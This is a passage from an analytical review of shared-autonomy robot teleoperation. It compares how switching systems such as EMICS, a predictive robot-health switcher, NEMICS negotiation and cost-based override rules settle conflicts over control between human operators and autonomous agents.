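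Less joystick movement could mean that operators had less to correct, or that the robot did more of the work. Genua and colleagues did not count how often people opposed the robot. They have not yet tested the system without gaze, so they can't say how much the eye tracker contributed. In a search, gaze would probably help most when the operator is reading a sign, since HierEMICS detects only that the operator is facing the screen.

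### Goals proposed by a language model

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model supplies the missing list by proposing goals for a robot arm, such as opening an oven, based on a description of the scene. The operator's joystick commands then raise or lower the probability of each goal. If the commands point away from the movements needed for every proposed goal, the robot returns full control to the operator. BOIR cannot do this because it always picks a goal from its list.

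The agent starts to help only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and its commands then have a weight of just 0.1. An operator can therefore hold the arm still with an opposing command one ninth as large as the agent's. A wrong guess does little harm, but the small weight also limits how much the agent can do while the operator is steering.

Twelve people compared this system with direct teleoperation and two other assistants. With it, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as with teleoperation, but spent less of that time at the controls. Eleven of the 12 preferred it.

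The study comes closer than the other two to describing a conflict for control. One of the rival assistants, CASPER, carries out a whole task by itself once it has chosen a goal. It often chose the wrong one, and people, who said it "kept interrupting", had to override it until it found the right one. The other rival, SAPS, blends its commands with the operator's. People told it their goal aloud but said it often resisted them, so telling the assistant the goal was not enough to prevent disagreement about how to reach it.

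Fu and colleagues describe the overrides of CASPER only in words. They measured how long people used the controls, but not how often someone took over from the robot or how soon the robot tried again.

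## Predicting where each level of autonomy will fail

HierEMICS still reacts to poor progress when the operator is attentive and not exploring. Ramesh and colleagues built a switcher that acts earlier. It forecasts how well the software and the operator would each handle the next stretch of the route, then gives control to whichever is forecast to do better. On a simulated course, operators had about a third as many conflicts with it as with EMICS, but they drove by hand for longer and responded more slowly in a second task.

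### A health score for robots

The switcher forecasts the robot's health, a single score for how well the robot can do its task in the current conditions. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou modelled this score on hospital charts that combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs (*Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, 2022). A robot's vitals are its progress towards the goal, its speed, jolts from the ground, growing errors in its estimated position and noise in its laser readings. Software turns each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning likely to perform badly or break down, and averages these probabilities into one value, P.

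The 2022 formula adds up P · log P over a period of time, which has an odd consequence. The product is 0 when P is 0, reaches its lowest point when P is about 0.37, and returns to 0 when P is 1. A robot that was certain to be suffering would therefore score as well as a perfectly healthy one. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control of the Degree of Automation Optimizing Robot Health*, found that the old score fluctuated too much and replaced it with

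H(t) = ∫ (1 − P(τ)) dτ, taken over the last T seconds

With a window of five seconds and a constant P of 0.3, health is 3.5. The user study reports scores of about this size. Those scores must come from a version like this one, because the 2022 formula never gives a positive number.

In the 2022 experiments, a robot drove itself through courses with different amounts of laser noise and difficult ground. Lower health went with longer completion times, with a correlation of −.93 in simulation and −.77 on a real robot. Some of this correlation comes from how health is measured, since two of the vitals get worse whenever the robot is slow.

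### Comparing two drivers in the same place

The switcher treats the planned path as a series of areas and chooses a level of autonomy for each:

α* = argmax H_exp(F, α)

F is the set of conditions that make driving harder in the area, α is a level of autonomy, and H_exp is the expected health for that combination. "Argmax" means choosing the α with the highest H_exp. The switcher makes this choice when the robot enters an area, and the operator can override it at any time.

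Ramesh and colleagues used four types of area and stored the expected health for each in a lookup table. They did not publish the values, so the numbers below are invented.

| Area | Expected health in autonomy | Expected health in teleoperation | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.5 | 4.2 | Autonomy |
| Laser noise | 3.2 | 4.0 | Teleoperation |
| Rough ground | 3.0 | 2.8 | Autonomy |
| Laser noise and rough ground | 2.1 | 2.7 | Teleoperation |

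Suppose the route crosses a clear area, a noisy area, another clear area and then rough ground. The operator gets control at the edge of the noisy area, and the agent takes it back on the far side. The agent then keeps driving over the rough ground, because the operator would do no better there.

EMICS cannot make this comparison, which is why it could keep changing drivers at the unmapped box in the Birmingham building.

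### What the designers supplied by hand

In a finished system, the robot would detect the conditions ahead with its camera, or a drone would scout the route. In the experiment, Ramesh and colleagues drew the areas to match where they had put the noise and the rough ground, and hard-coded which table entry applied to each. The switcher therefore had perfect information about where trouble began, which EMICS, the route planner and the operator lacked. A version that relied on a camera would sometimes miss a rough patch or detect one that wasn't there, and operators would probably contest it more often.

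The table values came from earlier simulations, but the origin of the teleoperation values is unclear because the robot drove itself in all the 2022 trials that Ramesh and colleagues cite as their source. Individual runs can also differ a lot from the average. In the real-robot trials, small differences in the angle at which the robot climbed onto a high-friction mat determined whether it crossed the mat or got stuck.

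The same trials are evidence against the method's assumption that trouble in one area does not affect the next. In some of them, the robot briefly lost track of its position on the mat and then could not find a safe path, even with its goal reset. An agent that took control back at the edge of such an area might do so too soon.

Earlier designs did more of the prediction by calculation. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, simulated the robot a short time ahead under each level and chose the level with the highest health. The later controller, with the integral formula, could change level every second over a four-second forecast, so with two levels it compared 2⁴ = 16 sequences. It also modeled the operator. In one stretch, distraction cut the operator's speed to 30% of the maximum while laser noise limited the agent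 to 60%, and the controller gave control to the agent. The lookup table in the user study has no entry for a distracted operator, so it would hand over a noisy area even to someone busy with another task.

### Why earlier switches might cause fewer disputes

EMICS acts after about two seconds of poor progress, when the operator may already be halfway through a manoeuvre, whereas the predictive switcher acts at the edge of an area, before anyone has started to deal with the problem. Operators often switch in anticipation too, so its timing may be closer to theirs. One participant felt that it "made LoA switches that I would have".

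An override also lasts longer. If an operator takes control back to read a hazard sign, the predictive switcher makes its next decision only when the robot enters another area, so the operator would keep control for the whole inspection as long as the robot stayed in the same area. But if the operator were called away in the middle of a teleoperation area, the switcher would not respond, and the robot would stand idle until the operator came back or pressed the button.

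Ramesh and colleagues credit both the look-ahead and the richer health score for the drop in conflicts. The look-ahead probably matters more. A switcher that used the richer score without the look-ahead would misread the operator at the sign much as EMICS does, because after four seconds without movement the speed vital alone gives a 90% probability of suffering. Testing such a switcher alongside the other two would show how much each change contributes.

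A simulation in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* also supports looking ahead. The task was to bring a small drone down to a target altitude with the lowest total penalty for poor control and the burden of switching. A rule that gave control to the human whenever the error was large had a penalty of 55.3, worse than leaving the human (43.2) or the software (45.6) in charge throughout. A forward-looking policy had a penalty of 40.5, even though it switched about twice as often as the error rule, so the timing of the switches mattered more than their number. However, the "human" was a simple controller, and the policy had exact information about how likely that controller was to override.

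### The comparison with EMICS

Fifteen people drove a simulated four-wheeled robot once with each switcher while comparing pairs of three-dimensional objects. A technical error made one person's data unusable. Ramesh and colleagues told the participants to put the robot's safety first and gave them no training with either switcher. The experimenters also set the waypoints, so operators had little reason to pursue goals of their own.

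The experimenter's conflict count in the table uses the two-second rule.

| Average per trial | EMICS | Predictive switcher | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 3.9 | 1.7 | Yes |
| All switches | 13.7 | 11.8 | No |
| Run time | 171 s | 178 s | No |
| Robot health | 3.51 | 3.59 | No |
| Share of time driven by hand | 36% | 45% | Yes |
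| Response time in the object task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s | Yes |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 50.0 | 46.7 | No |

The published test statistic for the experimenter's count of conflicts is possible only if all 14 operators had fewer conflicts with the predictive switcher. When asked which switcher they would want in a new environment, nine operators chose the predictive one, four had no preference and one chose EMICS.

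Health, which the switcher is supposed to maximize, barely changed. The article's text overstates the gain under autonomy by giving EMICS a score of 3.33, which is the figure for manual driving. The results table gives 3.58 for EMICS and 3.79 for the predictive switcher, and that difference is not significant either. The data support the claim that operators disagreed less with the predictive switcher, but not Ramesh and colleagues' conclusion that it improves the robot's safety.

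The slower responses are a real drawback. Operators judged about 27 pairs of objects instead of 30, although that difference was not significant and their accuracy stayed just under 90%. These averages match 15 people rather than 14, so the object-task data apparently include the participant whose other data the researchers discarded. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra manual driving. Their health-bar experiment had a similar trade-off between manual driving and accuracy.

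### Did operators object less because they drove more?

The agent drove less, which gave the operator less to object to, but that explains only part of the drop in conflicts. Its driving time fell by 10%, from 109 seconds per trial under EMICS to about 99, while the conflicts counted by the experimenter fell by 66%. Per minute of autonomous driving, conflicts fell from 3.5 to 1.3.

Where the operator drove probably mattered more than how long. As intended, the predictive switcher gave the operator the stretches that were hard for the software, where people are most likely to want the joystick. A much simpler rule, such as always leaving marked trouble spots to the operator, might work as well. A further study could give operators control for the same 45% of the time, but at random places. If conflicts fell just as far, the forecasts would not explain the drop.

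The switch totals suggest that the agent did more than refrain from switching. If each conflict involves two switches, conflicts account for almost all the switches under EMICS, but with the predictive switcher 7.4 switches per trial were uncontested. With HierEMICS, by contrast, contested and uncontested interventions fell by similar proportions. Ramesh and colleagues do not separate the agent's switches from the operator's, so operators may have made some of the 7.4 switches unprompted.

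Involving the operator more may also have benefits that the study did not measure. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task* (2025) compared switches initiated by the robot with switches initiated by the operator. The robot's switches made the task more efficient and reduced workload, but operators understood the situation better when they did the switching themselves.

### Small areas and smarter mistakes

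Ramesh and colleagues warn that small areas could cause several switches in quick succession, and therefore more conflicts. If clear and noisy patches alternated every metre and the robot travelled at half a metre per second, the level of autonomy would change every two seconds, faster than the 6.4-second cycle calculated for EMICS. An operator who wanted to keep driving would have to override the agent at every clear patch.

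Merging short areas or requiring a minimum gain in health before a switch would help reduce rapid switching. Ramesh and colleagues instead plan to blend the operator's and the agent's commands so that control shifts gradually, but this could replace rapid switching with a standoff between operator and agent.

The participant who preferred EMICS agreed that the predictive switcher was better at choosing the level, but said EMICS made "silly mistakes which are easier to identify and correct", while the predictive switcher might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". This is only one person's opinion, but it shows a weakness in measuring success by conflicts. If the table wrongly assigned a rough area to the agent, an operator who had come to trust the switcher might accept the decision, and the trial would count as free of conflict. Ramesh and colleagues did not record whether the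 switches operators accepted were correct.

### Tests on real robots

Ramesh and colleagues planned to continue with real robots, but no test of the predictive switcher on them appears to have been published since. *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, Ramesh's 2025 doctoral thesis, instead uses the health score to help one operator decide which of several robots needs attention first.

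The closest work on a real robot is *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024). Before setting out, the robot simulates its task many times and reports its confidence in outcomes such as arriving within 60 seconds. Falling debris can make this forecast obsolete, so during the task the software compares sensor readings with the simulation's predictions. It measures surprise by adding the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If four possible outcomes had probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 and the third one happened, the sum would be 0.01. A sum below a set threshold triggers a new simulation and a new report to the supervisor.

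In tests with simulated and real robots, the index responded to unexpected observations. A predictive switcher could use such a check to detect when its table no longer fits the route. But only the human supervisor could change the level of autonomy in these tests, so no override cycle could arise.

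## Rules for which side yields

HierEMICS and the forecasting switcher prevented many disputes, but operators still had two to five conflicts per trial. When the operator and the AI agent both try to drive, a rule has to determine who gets control. Three cases show how much the rule has to handle. In each, the operator is in control and the agent tries to take over.

- The operator has stopped at a hazard sign and needs 20 seconds to read it. The agent should yield.
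- The operator has left the desk, fainted or lost the radio link. The agent should get control.
- The operator is driving at the robot's top speed of 0.4 m/s towards a low pipe one metre ahead. The laser scanner has detected the pipe, but the operator hasn't seen it. The robot will hit it in 2.5 seconds, so the agent should get control at once, if only to stop.

### The operator has the last word

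The simplest rule is that once the operator overrides the agent, the agent may not take over again until the operator hands control back. This prevents override cycles, because a cycle needs a second takeover by the agent. Human-initiative control is the strictest version, since the agent can never take over on its own.

This works well at the hazard sign, where the operator loses control at most once, presses the button and goes on reading. It works badly when nobody is at the controls. If an operator overrides the agent and then walks away, the robot stands idle until they come back. If the radio link fails, nobody can hand the driving to the agent. At the pipe, the agent can step in if the operator has never overridden it, but an earlier dispute over a hazard sign would leave it locked out.

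If the ban ended after a set time, it would be the same as the pause that follows every EMICS switch, and no single length suits both long inspections and short absences.

Final human overrides also waste the machine's information. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) describe human leadership as the usual principle in human-machine cooperation and argue that its disadvantages grow as sensors improve. A networked car can have data about traffic far beyond the driver's view, and infrared sensors could give firefighters in exoskeletons vital information about their surroundings. The laser reading of the pipe is another example.

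Designers often make an exception for danger. Rothfuß (2022, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*) notes that existing systems commonly take control in response to a specific event, usually a safety-critical one. Such an exception would protect the robot from the pipe, but it depends on accurate detection. In the Birmingham building, false readings from shiny surfaces could have triggered it repeatedly.

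### Asking for consent

EMICS takes control first and lets the operator object afterwards. *Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) describes a design in which one side proposes a trade of control and the other must agree before control changes hands. If they have not agreed by the end of a timeout, the system resolves the disagreement using priorities that the designer has set for the task.

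If the agent must request permission before moving the robot, an operator who is reading a hazard sign can refuse, and the robot stays where it is. The operator then doesn't have to drive back and find the lettering again. However, the operator has to answer every request, and the agent may send another a few seconds later because a refusal does not change its goal.

An operator's silence is harder to handle because the operator may be absent, or may be too absorbed in a sign to notice the question. Most of the Toulouse operators who kept overriding the returning robot had missed several visual alerts while staring at the camera image. A preset priority treats both cases alike. If silence counts as consent, the operator looking at the sign loses control, and if it counts as refusal, the absent operator's robot stands idle.

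The length of the timeout is also a problem. Rothfuß allows people about two seconds to react to each option, so four seconds to choose between teleoperation and autonomy. At top speed the robot covers 1.6 metres in four seconds, so it would hit the pipe well before the timeout ended. A two-second timeout would leave half a second to stop, but it would also cut off operators who were just about to refuse.

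A symmetrical consent rule also requires the operator to get the agent's agreement before taking the joystick, for example when the agent is driving towards a box that only the camera shows. Few people would accept that on a real robot, so a designer would probably let operators take control freely and require consent only for the agent's takeovers.

### Making offers and conceding over time

Negotiation shows how much each side wants control, which a refusal alone does not, because each side holds out longer when more is at stake. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) added negotiation to EMICS, and Rothfuß's dissertation describes the method in full.

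The new switcher, NEMICS, proposes a change of level where EMICS would make the change itself. The operator can also propose a change. Each side selects a level, the operator by pressing one of two buttons. A bar on the screen shows the time left in the four-second negotiation. Either side can concede at any time by selecting the other's level.

The agent first gives each level a utility between 0 and 1. The level in use gets 1 − g, where g is the goal-directed motion error on a scale from 0 to 1. The other level always gets 0.8. Rothfuß used a fixed value because it is difficult to predict how well the other driver would do. The agent demands the level with the higher utility, then lowers its target as time passes:

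target(t) = 1 − (t/T)^(1/ε)

T is the deadline and ε the concession rate. The agent concedes once the target has fallen by more than the gap Δ between the two utilities. (One sentence in the dissertation has this the wrong way round, which would make the agent concede at the very start.) The moment of concession is therefore

t = T · Δ^ε

With ε = 1, the target falls steadily. With a smaller ε, the agent holds out for most of the time and gives in late, as people tend to. Rothfuß had 27 people bargain with a program over four options worth different numbers of points to them, with 12 seconds to agree. In the trials with enough offers to fit a curve, the average ε was 0.2. Several people waited until the last second to make a second offer.

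The next table uses the four-second deadline and assumes that a robot standing still has an error of 1.

| Situation | Error g | Utility of current level | Utility of other level | Agent concedes, ε = 1 | Agent concedes, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has stopped at the sign, agent wants control | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Operator is driving slowly, agent wants control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 s | 3.1 s |
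| Agent is driving well, operator wants control | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 s | 2.9 s |

The agent takes longest to yield when the robot is stationary, as it is during every inspection. Negotiation changes how the agent pursues a mistaken request, but the way it forms such requests stays the same because it still measures only progress.

The gap can never exceed 0.8, so the agent always concedes before the deadline. An operator who never yields always wins, which makes this rule a delayed form of operator priority. Rothfuß points out that people could exploit this.

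A concession also doesn't prevent the next request. If NEMICS pauses after conceding and builds up its error as EMICS does, and concedes at the steady rate, it will request control three times during a 20-second inspection, after 2.2, 10.8 and 19.4 seconds. The operator keeps the joystick throughout but spends about seven seconds in dispute. One participant in the experiment wanted to "not have to communicate the LOA multiple times".

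### Negotiation tested against EMICS

Ten experienced robot operators drove a simulated robot through a disaster site of about 720 square metres, once with EMICS and once with NEMICS, in an order that varied between operators. The course included two areas meant to provoke conflicts. Each contained a victim and three red balls, and operators had to leave the route and drive right up to every ball. The camera showed some obstacles there that the laser scanner could not detect. Elsewhere, sensor noise slowed the agent for 15 seconds, and operators had to add three-digit numbers for another 15.

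| Average per trial | EMICS | NEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes (conflicts with EMICS, successful negotiations with NEMICS) | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Completion time | 238 s | 231 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Rothfuß reports these averages without significance tests, but the dissertation lists every operator's results. Seven of the ten operators had fewer collisions with NEMICS and the other three had the same number, a pattern that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The differences in workload and completion time are less certain. Two operators found negotiation more demanding, three were slower with it, and a paired test gives p-values of about 0.08 for workload and 0.15 for time.

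The timing of the collisions is the best evidence that negotiation helped. With EMICS, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during a conflict, while with NEMICS only one of eight happened during a negotiation. The number of other collisions hardly changed, with six under EMICS and seven under NEMICS. Disputes were nearly as common with NEMICS but much less dangerous, probably because the operator could keep steering during them.

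In this course, the operator could see obstacles that the agent could not detect, so leaving the operator in control was usually right. The pipe is the opposite case, which the experiment didn't include. NEMICS would probably not start a negotiation in that case, because a robot moving at full speed towards its goal has almost no error, so the agent would rate teleoperation at close to 1.

The experiment didn't include an absent operator either. The operator doing sums was still at the desk and had good reason to accept the agent's help. If nobody responds, the outcome depends on how the interface treats silence. If the agent yields when it gets no response, nobody would be controlling the robot.

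Eight of the ten operators found EMICS more intrusive, but only five found NEMICS more intuitive, and four found EMICS more intuitive. One said that an operator concentrating on the task could miss a negotiation, and suggested a beep. At least four wanted more direct influence, such as getting control immediately when they asked for it. This would be easy to add and would remove the delay in the last row of the concession table.

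### Who decides when time runs out

In NEMICS the operator wins if neither side gives in. Rothfuß compared this arrangement with three others in a driving simulator. Thirty-three people rode in a highly automated car through a 12-by-8 grid of intersections and tried to reach the far corner quickly. At each intersection, the person and the car had up to nine seconds to choose a direction. The person could see the traffic waiting in each direction. The car's software had data on the traffic further ahead, but its data on the next intersection were sometimes wrong.

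| Rule | If they still disagree at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Human leads | The car follows the person at once, without resisting |
| Automation leads | The car ignores the person's proposal |
| Negotiation | The car concedes over time and gives in at the end |
| War of attrition | The car may concede, but has the final say |

In a war of attrition, the penalty for disagreeing grows with time, and each side holds out until the penalty outweighs what it expects to gain. People lost less time in traffic under this rule and under negotiation than under either form of leadership, and they rated these two rules as more satisfying, reliable and intuitive. Results did not differ significantly between the two, so who decided at the deadline seems to have mattered less than whether both sides could resist.

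One likely reason is that people can learn from the car's resistance. A car that gives in at once behaves the same whether its preferred route would save three seconds or 30. If the car resists, the person can infer that the other direction would take much longer. Participants complained that the car was "taking no responsibility" when they led, and called it "too dominant" when the software led, but they found human leadership the most transparent.

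The result doesn't apply directly to the hazard sign. Rothfuß designed the grid so that each side had information the other lacked, which favours any rule that combines their information. The intersection also gave the two sides a deadline, and the car drove on safely while they disagreed. An operator inspecting a sign has no deadline, and nine seconds is far too long at the pipe.

### Calculating when a takeover pays

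Two papers from August 2026 decide which side yields by calculating costs rather than by patience. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* and its companion, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), treat the person and the agent as a team minimizing one shared cost, which includes poor control and the effort of switching. Each takeover by the human adds *h* to the cost, mainly for redirecting attention, and the agent's part in a handover adds *a*.

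Suppose the agent is driving. Let D be the amount that the team would save in future costs if the human were driving instead, and p the probability that an override goes through without the agent's cooperation. The team has two alternatives to leaving the agent in control:

saving from an override = p · D − h

saving from an agreed handover = D − h − a

An override pays when D is at least h/p. It beats an agreed handover as long as D is no more than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

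p ≥ h/(h + a)

With the values in the drone test, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. The table works through four cases.

| D | p | Saving from an override | Saving from an agreed handover | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.015 | −0.05 | Override |
| 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Agreed handover |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.10 | Leave the agent in control |
| 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Agreed handover |

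Below the threshold, human control can still be worth its price, but the human should get it by agreement.

The printed rule is wrong in the third case. It calls for an agreed handover whenever D exceeds a/(1 − p), which is 0.29 here, even if doing nothing would be better. The proof in the companion paper also fails to compare a handover with doing nothing. Adding the condition that D must exceed h + a would fix the rule.

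The papers also define p differently. In the companion paper, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which a slow interface might reduce. In the drone paper, it is the human's propensity to override. The formula suits the first meaning better, because it subtracts h in full even when no override takes place. That makes sense for a failed attempt, which still takes effort, but not for an operator who never tries. If h were subtracted only when an override took place, the saving would be p · (D − h). The threshold would then disappear, because an override would be worthwhile whenever D exceeded h.

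The Birmingham robot's button always worked, so p was close to 1 under the companion paper's definition, and operators should have taken over whenever the benefit exceeded the effort. Their propensity to take over was separate from p, and it varied widely.

### Estimating how likely an override is

A robot in the field would have to learn the operator's propensity from experience. The drone paper proposes two methods. Over repeated runs of the same task, the software can divide the number of overrides at a given step by the number of times the agent was in control at that step and had not asked to hand over. Within a single run, it can update a moving estimate:

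new p = λ · old p + (1 − λ) · (1 if the operator overrides at this step, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0.5, one override raises the estimate to 0.55, and three steps without an override then lower it to 0.40. At ten steps a second, the effect of an override would halve in about 0.7 seconds. For a dispute to affect the estimate for about a minute, λ would have to be about 0.999.

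The estimate measures how often an operator intervenes, not whether the interventions are right. If p stays above the threshold, the drone paper suggests that the operator may be intervening too much and that designers could build the operator's trust in the autonomy. This would be bad advice in the hazard sign case, where the operator keeps overriding because the agent has the wrong goal.

### What the cost calculation has been shown to do

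Neither paper's tests involved people. In the drone test, the optimal policy beat both constant human control and constant autonomy, but it was given the exact propensity to override in advance, so the test did not evaluate the estimator. The paper's conclusion reports savings of 35% and 47%, although its results table supports only 6% and 11%.

Banik and Hovakimyan examined how the best policy changes with p in a simple one-dimensional system. The threshold for p was 0.636, but overrides became worthwhile only at about 0.68, since D also has to fall within a narrow range. When p was 0.9, overriding was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. In a second test, in which a simulated car kept to its lane at 15 metres per second, the policy cut the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with constant autonomy, but constant human control cut it by almost 18%. The threshold in this test was two thirds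 and p was 0.6, so overrides could never be worthwhile and the policy's gain must have come from agreed handovers.

When the operator is driving, the agent can take control only if the operator agrees. This prevents an override cycle at the hazard sign, but it leaves the robot idle when the operator is absent. The calculation also assumes that the operator and the agent weigh outcomes the same way and act on the same information. An operator who hasn't seen the pipe will not agree to hand over control, however large the computed saving.

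### Negotiating aloud over steps of a task

An operator can use buttons to choose a level but not to explain why, which they can do in speech. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a household robot that uses speech to negotiate with a person about who does each step of a job. Either side can make, accept or reject proposals.

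For each step, the software compares the robot's expected time, including the risk of failure, with a weighted cost for the person:

cost of asking the person = w · time needed / probability that they agree

The weight w makes a second of human effort count for more than a second of the robot's. Suppose a step takes a person 10 seconds, w is 2 and the person is 50% likely to help. Asking for help then counts as 40 seconds of the robot's time. If the robot would need 60 seconds on average to do the step itself, it asks. If the person sounds reluctant and the probability falls to 25%, asking counts as 80 seconds and the robot tries the step itself. A language model estimates the probability from the conversation so far.

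Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot controlled by a language model alone, on tasks such as assembling a toy car. MICoBot completed 78% of the tasks and the other robot completed 28%. Participants accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests for help at the start of the dialogue and 86% by the end. In one exchange, a participant told the robot to cut open a package. The robot replied that it couldn't but could fetch the scissors, and the participant agreed to cut the package open.

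MICoBot's advantage came partly from having a model of which steps it was likely to fail at, while the other robot kept taking on steps it couldn't do. People also did more of the work with MICoBot, 40% of the steps compared with 18%. In simulations, versions in which only one side could start a conversation did worse, which supports the case for two-way dialogue.

Dividing up steps is much easier than settling a dispute over a moving robot. MICoBot and its partner take turns working from a plan they both know, so no robot is driving off course or towards an obstacle while they talk. A refusal delays the work or leaves a step undone. When a human and an agent compete for live control, one of them is already steering, and the robot can travel a metre or two during a few seconds of conversation. Conversation can also fail. When one participant wanted to straighten some tissue paper in a gift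 box, MICoBot kept talking about the lid and the ribbons.

Speech would be most useful at the hazard sign, where the robot is standing still. An operator who said "I'm reading this, wait here" would give the agent a reason and a temporary goal, which a button press can't convey.

### The three cases side by side

The table assumes that the agent has recognised the problem and asks for control. For negotiation, it uses the steady concession rate.

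| Rule | Reading the sign | Operator absent | Pipe 2.5 s away | Added delay or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override is final | At most one interruption | Robot idle if the operator has overridden before | Crash if the operator has overridden before | Operator has to hand control back |
| Consent, silence means no | Operator keeps control | Robot idle | Crash unless the operator agrees in time | One answer per request |
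| Consent, silence means yes | Operator loses control if they miss the question | Agent drives after the timeout | Crash if the timeout is too long | One answer per request, plus the timeout |
| Negotiation | Operator keeps control but faces repeated requests | Depends on how silence counts | Crash unless the operator gives in quickly | Up to 3.2 s per dispute |
| Cost calculation | Operator keeps control | Robot idle, since nobody can agree | Crash unless the operator agrees in time | Effort of switching, which the rule counts as a cost |
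| Spoken negotiation | Operator can explain and keep control | No answer | Too slow | Several seconds of talk |

The sign inspection is the easiest case because any rule that leaves the operator in control until they agree to a switch will protect it. These rules differ mainly in how often they interrupt the inspection.

These rules are harder to apply when the operator is absent, because they rely on an answer or on a guess about what silence means. With a head-pose camera like the one in HierEMICS, the robot could treat silence as refusal if the operator is facing the screen and as consent if the chair is empty. A lost radio link would be simpler to handle because the robot can detect it directly. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes making such choices part of the robot's planning. As the operator's engagement declines, the planner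 could delay an action, ask for confirmation or proceed alone, depending on how each choice would affect later cooperation. The short paper gives no experimental details.

A rule that waits for a considered answer is too slow at the pipe. If the operator needs two seconds to react, the robot has half a second left. To prevent the crash, the agent needs only the right to stop the robot. Once the robot has stopped, the two can settle who drives next by consent, negotiation or speech, and the operator has time to learn about the pipe. A false alarm would take a few seconds and an answer to resolve. The right to stop would do no harm at the hazard sign, where the robot has already stopped.
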